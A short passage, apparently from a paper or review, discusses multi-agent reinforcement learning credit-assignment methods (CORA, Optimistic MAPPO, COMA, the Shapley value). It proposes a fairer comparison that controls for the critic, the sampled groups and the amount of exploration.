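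The experiments included Optimistic MAPPO, which is designed to keep agents from giving up on an action too soon after bad outcomes. It beat MAPPO and HAPPO but not CORA on the hilly surface, so optimism seems to help, though it may not explain all of CORA's advantage.

A fairer test would give COMA, the Shapley value and CORA the same critic, the same sampled groups and the same amount of random exploration. It would also include an equal split of the advantage, which CORA's program returns when it has no group inequalities to satisfy. If CORA's gains come from those inequalities, it should beat the Shapley value mainly in tasks like the crate example, where interactions among three or more agents can't be reduced to interactions between pairs.
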